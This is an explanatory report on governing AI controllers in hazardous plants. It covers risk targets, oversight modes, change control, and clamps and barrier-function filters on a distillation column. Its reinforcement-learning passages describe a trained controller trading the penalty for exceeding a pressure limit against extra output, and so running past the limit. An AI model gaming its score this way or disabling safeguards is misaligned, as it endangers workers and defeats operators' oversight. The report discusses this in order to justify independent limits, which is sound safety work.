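# Governing AI Control in Industrial Plants: Risk Limits, Safe States, Change Control and Operator Override

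## How a hazardous plant is controlled and where AI enters

Chemical plants and refineries handle materials that can burn, explode or poison, often hot and under pressure. Process safety is the discipline of keeping those materials contained. *Managing Process Safety* (2025), a chapter from AIHS, Australia's professional body for workplace safety, describes process safety as concerned with unlikely but severe incidents. It notes that in many of these incidents, managers had failed to distinguish process safety from ordinary occupational safety.

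Automatic controllers have adjusted the valves in hazardous plants for decades. Some plants now use an AI controller for part of this work. This is a learned model whose outputs set valves or setpoints (the target values that the ordinary automation maintains). Governing an AI controller means establishing who decides how much risk is acceptable, who builds the limits around the controller, who may change it and who may switch it off. The answers depend heavily on the control equipment the plant already had. A hypothetical distillation column, with illustrative figures, shows how that equipment works.

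### One control cycle

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. If the steam makes vapour faster than the condenser can condense it, the pressure rises.

Suppose the operators want a pressure of 4.8 bar and a sensor measures 4.9. The sensor sends its reading to the basic process control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the plant at its setpoints. The system subtracts the setpoint from the reading and opens the cooling-water valve in proportion to the difference. With a gain of 20 percentage points per bar, an error of 0.1 bar opens the valve by 2 points at once. A second term adds up the error over time. With an integral time of five minutes, it opens the valve by a further 2 points for every five minutes that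 this error lasts. The pressure falls, the sensor takes a new reading and the calculation repeats, typically every second or so.

An AI controller would usually leave this loop in place and change only its setpoint. On a hot afternoon, when the cooling water is warm, a higher pressure lets the condenser handle more vapour, so a model trained to increase output will tend to raise the setpoint. On the example column, the setpoint may not exceed 5.0 bar.

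If the cooling-water pump fails, the loop opens its valve fully, but no water flows. At 5.2 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator should cut the steam. At 6.0 bar the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, logic and valve, shuts off the steam automatically. This is called a trip. If the trip also fails, the pressure opens a relief valve at 7.0 bar by lifting a disc against a spring, and vapour escapes to a flare. The relief valve needs no electricity or software. The operator has four minutes between the alarm and the trip if the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute, but only 24 seconds if it rises by 2 bar a minute.

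Even a modest plant has many such chains. *OperAItor* (2026), an open-source simulation of a reactor and distillation process that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour, includes eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions.

### From feedback loops to language models

Engineers arrange a plant's controllers in layers according to how fast they act. In the usual arrangement, described in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), an optimiser at the top chooses economic operating points every few hours or days, a supervisory controller carries them out, and a regulatory layer acts on the equipment within seconds. In practice, plants rarely use the optimiser, and manual control is still common, according to *Supervisory control*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

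The regulatory layer consists of feedback loops like the one above. Engineers connect them with simple rules, such as a selector that compares two loops' outputs for a steam valve and sends the valve the smaller one. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, argues that such elements can control complex processes with limited information about the process, and disputes the view that model predictive control has made these elements outdated.

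Model predictive control, the main form of advanced process control, chooses valve moves by forecasting their effects. At each step it searches for the series of moves that will keep the forecast pressure closest to target over, say, the next hour, with a penalty on large moves and a constraint that the pressure stay below 5.0 bar. It makes the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Most industrial versions use a linear model, which assumes that doubling a move doubles its effect. That assumption holds only near the usual operating point. Refineries and petrochemical plants use the method, but according to the NTNU slides, it is much less common elsewhere than people expected around 1990.

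Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation into training. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score and adjusts itself until it scores well. The result is a function that turns measurements into valve positions or setpoints. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) distinguishes two uses: tuning an ordinary controller, and learning the control policy itself. The second is harder to govern because engineers can convey their intentions to the controller only through the score. Suppose the score adds one point for each extra tonne of product and deducts ten points for each bar above 5.0. If running at 5.2 bar yields three extra tonnes, it gains three points and loses two, so the trained controller will run at 5.2 bar. A limit that must hold therefore has to be enforced outside the model too.

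A language-model agent reads a text summary of measurements, alarms and procedures and writes a proposed action, which other software converts into a setpoint or a command. It can reason about faults that no rule covers, but it can also name equipment that does not exist or ignore a valve's limits. For such reasons, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) considers language models unsuitable as direct controllers. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) calls their direct deployment in safety-critical settings unacceptable. Both papers place the model at a higher level of the control system, where it proposes actions that something else checks.

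Simulations support placing AI at the supervisory level, though the benefit is less clear. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let an agent set new composition targets every five minutes for a model predictive controller. Compared with predictive control alone, the agent had roughly a third of the accumulated error when the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, but about ten times as much when the column only had to hold steady against disturbances.

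Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, found a similar weakness on a simulated plant with a reactor and recycle streams. The feedback loops acted every 36 seconds, while the language model acted at most every 15 minutes and could not operate valves. Three of the 156 supervised runs ended in a trip, compared with none of the 39 runs under the full set of conventional controls, which also made more product. The language models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right decision was to do nothing. These results probably overstate how well the models would perform on a real plant, since the simulator they consulted had the exact state of the plant and the current disturbance.

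In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) work at a lower level of control. They assign an agent to each feedback loop and use fixed rules to settle every conflict, regardless of what the agents write. They tested this on the ventilation of a dairy barn, where a five-minute cycle is fast enough.

In December 2025 nine national cyber and security agencies published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which places predictive machine learning at the operational levels, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and language models in the business networks above. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Emerson's product launch of December 2026 is consistent with this placement. Cassels (2026),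 in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*, reports agents for HYSYS, a process simulator, and Unified PIMS, a planning tool, both used well above the level of field devices. Honeywell's Experion Cognition operates closer to the process, with agents that make recommendations and automated decisions in the control room. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a Borouge site in Abu Dhabi.

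Reinforcement learning now controls valves directly in a few places. But Braniff and Tian (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* that chemical processing has yet to adopt it widely, largely because engineers find the algorithms hard to trust and slow to train.

The "AI" label is a poor guide to what a product does in a plant. Jonathan Alexander, who manages AI for manufacturing at the chemicals company Albemarle, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that vendors have rebranded existing products as AI to attract investment. A manager who approves an "AI upgrade" may be getting a familiar type of predictive controller with a chat window added, or a neural network that moves the steam valve.

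### Advisory and closed-loop operation

Whatever the method, its output can reach the process in two ways. In advisory operation, a person enters or rejects each recommendation. In closed-loop operation, the output reaches the process without a person approving each move.

Evonik, the German chemicals company, described an advisory system in November 2026. Its Oxeno business simulated more than a million operating states of its plants and trained fast models on the results. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, a dashboard now recommends within seconds an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator decides whether to follow it. Steam use per tonne fell by about six per cent in the first applications.

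An AI system can also advise operators by warning them of a problem without recommending a setpoint. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a pilot AI system predicts dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), and operators have acted on at least two of its alerts.

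The best-documented case of closed-loop AI control is a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has controlled the column in routine production for more than four years.

On the example column, an advisory model might suggest raising the setpoint from 4.8 to 4.9 bar, and the operator would consider the trend, the weather and the feed before deciding whether to enter the new value. A closed-loop model that acts every five minutes makes 144 such moves in a twelve-hour shift. No operator could weigh each of them, and closed-loop operation is attractive because it removes the need to. The operator's task changes from approving moves to noticing when they have gone wrong, which is harder to do and much harder to verify. CISA urges caution with AI that acts directly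 on control because a problem can escalate before the operators know of it.

An advisory system offers less protection than it seems to if the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the system works as a closed loop with a delay. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who sees something inexplicable is obliged to turn the system off. He worried that less experienced staff would carry out recommendations without asking why the plant had changed.

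### Four layers of authority

Authority over an AI controller divides into four layers. The response times below are orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What it decides | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk decisions | How much risk the plant may run, and for what benefit | Board and senior managers | Years | Audits, incident statistics, risk studies, business cases |
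| Change control | Whether an alteration to the model, limits, equipment or staffing may go ahead | Engineers who review it and a manager who authorises it | Days to weeks | The proposal, test results, hazard reviews |
| Operator authority | Whether to accept, override or disconnect the AI, or stop the plant | Control-room and field operators | Minutes | Trends, alarms, reports from the field, sounds and smells |
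| Engineered limits and trips | Whether the process has reached a value at which it must stop | Engineers in advance; equipment at the moment of action | Seconds or less | A few measured values |

The layers cannot do each other's work, most obviously because they act at different speeds. In the pump failure above, the example column goes from alarm to trip in four minutes, which is too little time for a board to convene or for change control to review a new pressure limit properly. Whatever such an event requires must already be in place, whether a threshold, a valve or a trained person with permission to act.

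But the fast layers act on very little information. A trip only compares a measured value with a set limit. The example column's trip does nothing at 5.9 bar and closes the steam valve at 6.0, whether the cause is a failed pump, a faulty sensor or a deliberate test. If the AI has held the column at 4.95 bar for six months to gain output, and the vessel wall has corroded in the meantime, the trip does nothing because no measured pressure has crossed a threshold. Deciding whether the plant should run that way at all means considering money, maintenance and the people who live nearby.

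Operators can learn things that a plant's instruments do not measure. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, described to Chemical Processing an operator who learned that a belt had broken on a cooling fan. The advanced controller had a temperature reading but no information about the belt. The operator recognised that it would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, adjusted its model to hold the rate during the repair, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. That operator would still be poorly placed to decide how often the company may accept a major release, because one person on one shift does not see the other plants or the consequences outside the site, and has production targets to meet that night.

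Executives have the widest view, but they wait longest for evidence of whether the plant is safe. The example column's tolerable frequency of a major release is 1 in 100,000 per year. A column with ten times that frequency would still have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of a major release in 30 years, so the board can infer almost nothing from a clean record about which of the two it owns. It depends instead on the engineers' calculations, which remain valid only while change control keeps the plant as the engineers described it.

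The table has no row for the AI vendor, although the vendor often knows more about the controller than anyone in the four layers. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes how Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company, builds its reinforcement-learning controllers. The customer supplies two years of process history, an online service builds a simulator from it and trains a model in the simulator, and the finished model goes to a control station at the customer's site. The plant's engineers receive a working controller and a report. If the plant later changes, they can disconnect the model, but they may be unable to retrain it without the vendor.

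Some vendors also keep some control over their products after delivery. Vyas and colleagues warn that a language model in the cloud may change without notice, which changes the advice on the operator's screen without any decision by the plant. CISA notes that some industrial devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection to work. It advises plant owners to ask whether the product can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also advises them to specify in the contract the conditions under which plant staff can disable the AI.

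## How executives set the risk an AI controller may run

A board that wants to put an AI controller on the example column has to choose the maximum accident frequency it will accept, such as one major release in 100,000 years, even when specialists do the arithmetic. The engineer who designs the column's trip needs that figure, because a statement that the board has a low appetite for safety risk does not settle whether one shut-off valve is enough or the column needs two.

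### Appetite, tolerable risk and the duty to do more

Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk that an organisation's leaders choose to accept in pursuit of its aims. It covers financial and reputational risk as well as safety. A board could accept a high risk that an AI project never pays for itself, but refuse any increase in the chance of a major release of hazardous material.

A tolerable-risk criterion is the highest frequency of a stated harm that a company will put up with, whatever it stands to gain. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, gives the example of a company that tolerates a yearly risk of death of 3 in 100,000 for any one employee, from all causes combined. The group would prefer the name "maximum tolerated risk", since the figure is only the upper limit of what the company will tolerate.

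Even when the risk is below the criterion's maximum, British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risk into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask the company to reduce it further. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if the company has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

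HSE calls the figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. It concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction work killed about 1 worker in 21,000 in 1999/2000, so a company that adopted the 1 in 1,000 limit as its own criterion would allow about twenty times the risk of death that construction workers faced that year.

HSE still relies on this framework, but describes it as a basis for its own decisions, not as guidance for companies. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the related guidelines for its inspectors, but did not intend to change the framework's principles. A British board therefore has to choose and defend its own number. Singapore's regulator goes further and sets a target for individual accident scenarios. According to the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *FAQ for ALARP Demonstration Guidelines*, the target can apply to any major-accident scenario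 that could kill someone, and it has no "broadly acceptable" region for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

Under the duty to go further, a company asks what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then why it has not done so. These two questions come from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn. (COMAH is the British law on major-accident sites.) The company may decline a reasonable measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that the regulator's guidelines do not define "gross". The withdrawn guidance mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit, and valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

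Suppose the example column already meets its target of one major release in 100,000 years, a release would kill ten people, and a second shut-off valve would cut the frequency to one in a million years. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.0018 deaths on average (9 in a million per year, times 20 years, times ten people). At £1.65 million per death prevented, this benefit is worth about £3,000. Even at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10, the company would not have to spend more than about £30,000, though a real assessment would also count the damage and clean-up costs that the valve avoids.

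When the risk is already this low, a cost-benefit calculation justifies little further spending on safety. A company may still have to do more, because HSE expects it to follow good practice as a minimum, whatever its risk estimates. If good practice for such a column includes the second valve, HSE would expect the company to fit it even if the calculation shows that the cost outweighs the benefit.

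HSE's two questions also reveal a choice that the business case for an AI controller can hide. If the AI increases profit by running the column at 5.0 bar instead of 4.8, the company could reduce the risk by staying at 4.8. It should compare the cost of the lost output with the safety benefit, as it would for a valve, and record the comparison.

### From the board's figure to the column's target

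The company in the running example tolerates a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for its most exposed worker. This is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers and a hundred times higher than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Ten major scenarios on the site could kill this worker, and a release from the column is one of them. If the ten share the total equally, the column's share is:

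1 in 10,000 per year ÷ 10 = 1 in 100,000 per year

This is the column's tolerable frequency of a major release. Like the rest of the example, the figures are illustrative.

Companies commonly divide the tolerable risk by ten to set the limit for each possible major accident. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that industry generally accepts this rule on the reasoning that a site may have about ten similar possible accidents, but warns that the rule is very generic and will often not fit.

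These consultants reach the same target for individual risk differently. They start from HSE's 1 in 1,000, divide by ten to allow for other risks, and then take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between the result and 1 in a million. Two companies can therefore have the same target for different reasons. If an eleventh scenario is found, a company that recorded its reasoning knows that each share falls to 1 in 110,000, while a company that inherited the figure does not know whether to change it.

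For simplicity, the division assumes that the list of scenarios is complete, allots the whole 1 in 10,000 to process accidents, and gives each scenario an equal share. If falls, vehicles and other everyday hazards already expose the worker to a risk of 2 in 100,000, only 8 in 100,000 is left, and each scenario gets 1 in 125,000. If the risk from a storage tank cannot reasonably be reduced below 3 in 100,000, the tank needs three of the original ten shares, which leaves seven for the other nine scenarios.

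The target is also set as if every release would kill this worker. Someone who works 42 hours a week is on site a quarter of the time. If half the releases in those hours were fatal to them, a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 would mean a risk of death of 1 in 800,000, so the simplification would overstate the risk by a factor of eight. An engineer who uses some of that margin to justify a higher release frequency may underestimate the risk, because people are more likely to be near a column when it is running abnormally, having been sent to look at it.

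It can also be hard to tell which worker is most exposed. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician faces the higher risk, even though more operators die, because there are fewer technicians to share it. If the accident happens, each of the 30 operators across five shifts has a one in five chance of being killed, while each of the eight technicians has a one in two chance.

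The most serious omission from a measure of individual risk is the number of deaths. A worker's individual risk is the same whether a release kills one person or fifty. HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents with many victims. Under this limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based its criteria on the risk around the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, a risk ministers had judged just tolerable.

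Stanley and colleagues consider this societal risk the more relevant test at major-hazard sites, and usually the stricter one. The targets they propose for a single scenario become stricter as the number of deaths rises. For ten deaths, they suggest 1 in 100,000 per year at an existing plant and 1 in a million per year for a new plant or a new project at an existing one. If a release from the example column could kill ten people, the column's target would be acceptable for an existing plant but ten times too lenient for a new project. A board that approves an AI controller for a twenty-year-old column therefore has to decide which standard applies. The discussion of trips covers the calculation that tests whether the column meets its target.

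### How much the AI may do

The target applies to the column whether a person, an ordinary controller or an AI runs it. The board must still decide how much the AI may do without a person. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes one scheme for matching autonomy to consequence, with four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. The last column of the table illustrates how the modes could apply to this example.

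| Oversight mode | Human role | Suggested use | On the example column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | None in routine operation | Routine or very fast actions, within preset safety constraints | AI makes small corrections to the cooling water |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervises and can take over | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | AI moves the pressure setpoint between 4.6 and 5.0 bar while an operator watches |
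| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each action beforehand | High-consequence decisions, such as restoring service | AI proposes the steps of a restart and an operator approves each one |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds | Crises and unexpected events | Managers decide whether the AI may run at all during a site-wide cooling failure |

Human-in-the-loop corresponds to advisory operation. The two modes above it in the table are closed-loop operation, the first without a supervisor and the second with one. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a plant to use several modes at once or to switch between them. Human-in-command most closely resembles a board's work.

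Sharma and Pursiainen's criteria can conflict. A cooling failure on the column could have severe consequences, which favors human approval, but a fast rise in pressure leaves the operator only seconds before the trip, which favors automation. They accept automatic action where people are too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. A conventional trip already provides that automatic action on the column, so the speed of the hazard does not justify giving the AI more authority.

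The scheme is a conceptual argument based on standards and earlier research, with no trials or numerical thresholds. A board that adopts it must still define a high-consequence action. It could define one as any action that could lead to a release if one more safeguard failed, or as any action outside the range of conditions in which the company has tested the AI.

It is better for a board to exclude some uses entirely. It might rule that no AI controller may act during start-up or send commands to the safety instrumented system. The second rule is easy to audit because an inspector can check whether a connection exists. It also means the company doesn't have to argue about probabilities each time someone proposes an exception.

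### Who accepts leftover risk, and what the AI's absence may cost

Suppose a test shows that the column's trip valve closes too slowly. Engineers estimate that the frequency of a major release has risen to 1 in 10,000 per year and will stay there until a spare arrives. The production manager wants to keep running for a month. One month at that frequency would use up about four-fifths of the column's allowance for the year.

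The board should have decided beforehand who may agree to this. It might let the site manager accept a scenario up to its target, require a named executive to approve anything above the target, with an expiry date, and allow nobody to exceed a total risk to the worker of 1 in 10,000. Under that rule the production manager has to stop, because the column at 1 in 10,000 and nine other scenarios at 1 in 100,000 add up to nearly twice that limit. The short duration is a weak defence in any case. HSE says of machinery that if good practice requires a guard, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs.

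The same rule should apply to the AI controller. If a review finds that it behaves unpredictably when the feed changes, whoever decides to keep it in service is also accepting a risk, and that decision should not be made by someone whose production depends on the controller.

The board also has to decide how much production it will give up when the AI is off. Suppose the AI adds £4,000 of output a day. If the sales plan counts on that output every day, the plant falls behind the plan whenever someone disconnects the controller, and the shift supervisor has to explain why. If the plan allows for 30 days a year on ordinary control, the company has accepted a loss of £120,000 in advance. CISA advises plant owners to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. Staff are more likely to respect those thresholds if the budget already allows for the lost output.

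### What official guidance asks of leaders

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance for owners of critical infrastructure who are adding AI to operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

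Senior managers hold much of the responsibility for limiting the risk an AI controller may run. CISA considers commitment from leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer, essential. Before choosing AI, a company should ask whether an established technology would meet the need and whether it has the capacity to maintain an AI system. It should define the role of everyone involved, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. It should also limit how far the AI can actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

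CISA does not say who may accept the remaining risk, or how much of it. It says that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but does not specify which humans. Its list of people who should take part in governance includes leaders, technical experts, cybersecurity teams and vendors, but not process-safety managers.

The same gap appears in CISA's fictional business case for an AI that predicts generator failures. The case includes numerical goals to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and to improve equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. It also includes a ceiling on network load, but no limit on harm to people. That is reasonable for a maintenance tool whose stated risk is replacing equipment too early. But a company that used the same template for a pressure controller could approve the controller without stating how often a release would be tolerable.

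The agencies had a fair reason not to give a single risk limit. Their guidance is voluntary and covers dams and wastewater plants as well as chemical plants, so one figure would have been wrong for most readers. They could still have advised every owner to name the person who formally accepts the remaining risk.

The OECD is stricter about leaders' conduct. The third edition of its *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* allows senior leaders to delegate process-safety duties but not overall responsibility. They should understand the layers of protection between each hazard and an accident, and monitor process-safety indicators for each site and for the company. The document's questions for directors include whether they seek out bad news as well as good, and how confident they are that the safety systems are working as they should.

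The OECD also wants leaders to take part personally in assessing how proposed budget cuts would affect process safety. If a plant proposes to pay for an AI controller by removing one operator from each shift, that is a budget cut, and an executive should join the engineers in assessing it.

The 2005 Buncefield oil depot disaster in Britain injured more than 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion. In response, industry, regulators and unions drew up principles of process safety leadership, which according to HSE include board-level involvement and competence in safety management.

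### How these decisions go wrong

Many risk statements are too vague to forbid anything. "We will use AI responsibly," for example, allows almost any project. A board can test its statement by looking for a profitable proposal that the statement would require the company to refuse. "No AI controller may set the column above 5.0 bar" passes this test because it rules out running at 5.2 bar, which would make money.

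Bonuses tied to throughput can undo even a precise risk statement. Suppose a change to the AI's limits raises output by 2 per cent but increases the chance of a major release tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 per year. A plant manager who stays for three years has a 99.97 per cent chance of collecting the bonus without seeing a release. The OECD urges management to guard against the belief that accidents are rare events that will not happen during its tenure. For an individual manager that belief is nearly always correct, so urging is unlikely to be enough. The OECD also favours financial and career incentives for good safety performance. These help with major accidents only if performance measures include items such as overdue trip tests and hours spent with a safeguard bypassed.

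A board makes a mistake if it judges major-accident risk by its injury rate. AIHS found this mistake common to many process accidents, citing studies of Esso's gas plant at Longford and BP's refinery at Texas City. A site might halve its injuries from ten a year to five with better gloves and handrails. If the column's trip valve began to stick in the same year, the frequency of a major release might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. There would almost certainly be no release that year, so the board would see a 50 per cent improvement while one of its most serious risks had grown a hundredfold. AI can make the injury rate still more misleading. If the controller saves operators some walks through the plant, fewer of them will slip on the stairs, regardless of how well it controls the pressure.

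Risk added by small approvals is harder to catch because each approval can be sound on its own. Suppose a site approves twelve AI projects in two years, and each adds 2 in a million to the yearly risk of the most exposed worker. Every reviewer compares this increase with a scenario target of 1 in 100,000 and judges it minor. Together the projects add 24 in a million, nearly a quarter of the worker's total allowance. If the ten original scenarios had already used the whole allowance, the site is now over its limit without anyone having approved the excess.

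The 61508 Association explains that a company can make any risk look small by dividing it into more scenarios, and that how finely it divides them is largely arbitrary. A hundred scenarios at 1 in a million carry the same total risk as ten at 1 in 100,000, but each of the hundred looks broadly acceptable on its own. The Association therefore wants companies to apply targets for individual scenarios only in addition to the overall limit. For AI, this requires a running total of risk for each group of workers and a named person who must refuse the next project once the total reaches the limit.

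### Whether a number is worth having

There are good reasons to distrust numerical criteria. Stanley and colleagues find that similar plants with similar hazards use targets that sometimes differ by orders of magnitude, with no clear explanation. They have also seen assessments in which several errors cancelled out by chance. A target can also encourage bad design. The 61508 Association describes a tendency to design a plant without enough safety and then calculate how many instrumented functions it needs to meet the target.

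An average risk figure can also leave out what people object to. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, below the level often regarded as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because some of the deaths occurred when unscrupulous landlords avoided paying for simple checks on their tenants' heating.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent, but that crises often go beyond anything the designers modelled. If they are right, nobody can reliably estimate how often an AI controller will make its worst mistakes, and a risk calculation that includes such an estimate only looks rigorous.

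This last objection is valid but limited, because the target does not depend on such a figure. Engineers can assume that the AI will fail often, for example by pushing the column to its trip pressure once a year. They then check whether the remaining safeguards would all fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 of those occasions. Those safeguards are sensors, valves and relief devices, which engineers can test and have failure records for. This reasoning holds only while the AI cannot disable them.

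The other objections are good reasons to add other tests, as HSE does when it requires good practice whatever the estimate, but poor reasons to do without numbers. If a board declines to state a tolerable frequency, the engineer still sets one by choosing one valve or two, and that choice will reflect the project's budget or the engineer's habits. With a stated target, an engineer who thinks the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten can design for one release in a million years and explain the extra cost to the board.

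## Limits placed between the AI and the equipment

An AI controller's output affects the plant only when the control system acts on it. Before then, software can check, change or reject the output. This stops the AI's ordinary mistakes early, so the plant rarely needs the trip. The software does not replace the trip, which works separately.

The limits should run in the basic process control system or on their own hardware. If they run on the AI's server, one faulty update can disable both the AI and its limits. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa says the company built its AI into the control system at ENEOS Materials and kept the plant's existing interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action under set conditions.

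### Clamps, rate limits and input checks

A clamp keeps a value that the AI writes between a fixed minimum and maximum. On the example column, the AI may set the pressure between 4.6 and 5.0 bar (illustrative figures). If the model outputs 5.3 bar, the clamp passes on 5.0. If the output is far outside the range, it is safer to reject it and keep the old setpoint. A model that outputs 50 bar has probably failed, and a clamp would still set the pressure to 5.0 bar, the highest setpoint the AI is allowed.

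A clamp on the setpoint does not limit the pressure itself. If the cooling-water pump fails, the pressure can climb to the trip point while the setpoint stays at 4.8 bar.

A rate limit restricts how far a value may move in a given time. If the AI may change the setpoint by at most 0.05 bar every five minutes, one bad output does little harm, and the AI needs 40 minutes to go from 4.6 to 5.0 bar. Small moves in the same direction still add up, so engineers often also limit the total change in an hour or a shift. The limits should be looser in the safe direction, so that a rule that slows the opening of the steam valve does not slow its closing.

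The software must also check the measurements that the AI receives. It can reject a reading that is outside the transmitter's range, carries an old timestamp, has not changed for ten minutes or has jumped faster than the pressure can change. It can also monitor the AI's output and return to an ordinary setpoint if two cycles pass without a new one. These checks catch gross faults but miss a transmitter that has drifted by a few tenths of a bar.

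### The barrier condition

Clamps and rate limits apply the same rule whatever the plant is doing. A safety filter uses the plant's current state to predict the effect of each proposed action, and changes or rejects the action if the result would be too close to a limit.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures the distance to the limit. On the example column, h is 5.0 bar minus the pressure. At each step the filter requires:

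h(next) ≥ (1 − g) × h(now)

The number g, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance to the limit that the process may cover in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller g slows the approach. With g = 1, the filter only forbids crossing the limit in the next step.

Suppose g is 0.2, the filter runs once a minute, and the AI moves the steam valve directly. Each extra point of valve opening raises the pressure by 0.05 bar within the minute. The pressure is 4.5 bar, so h is 0.5. The next h must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the next pressure may not exceed 4.6 bar. The AI proposes to open the valve by 6 points, which would give 4.8 bar. The filter cuts the move to 2 points, which gives 4.6 bar.

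The filter returned 2 points because that is the permitted action closest to the AI's proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a projection problem, in which the filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the barrier condition. The filter does not change an action that already satisfies the condition.

If the AI keeps proposing more steam, the filter allows smaller and smaller rises:

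| Minute | Pressure (bar) | Distance to the limit (bar) | Highest next pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.40 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 4.68 | 0.32 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 0.26 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 4.96 |

The pressure never reaches 5.0. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof. After k steps, the distance to 5.0 is at least (1 − g)^k times the starting distance, which cannot be negative if the starting distance was not. The proof covers only the moments when the filter runs, so the steps must be short compared with how fast the pressure can change.

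Training alone does not guarantee that a controller will stay within a limit. As described earlier, extra output can outweigh the penalty for a violation in the training score. A standard reinforcement learning method limits the average violation to a set threshold, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this method gives only statistical guarantees and does not prohibit single violations. Suppose the pressure limit is 5.0 bar and the threshold is an average excess of 0.01 bar per run. A controller that stays below 5.0 bar in 99 runs and reaches the trip pressure of 6.0 bar in the hundredth would meet that threshold.

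### Bad measurements and wrong models

The proof assumes that the filter receives an accurate pressure reading. Suppose the column's transmitter reads 0.3 bar low. The AI raises the pressure, and the filter correctly holds the reading just under 5.0 bar while the true pressure approaches 5.3. The alarm is set at 5.2 bar, but it uses the same transmitter, so it does not sound until the true pressure is 5.5. The trip has its own sensor and still acts at a true 6.0 bar. If the cooling water then fails and the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute, the operator has two and a half minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of four.

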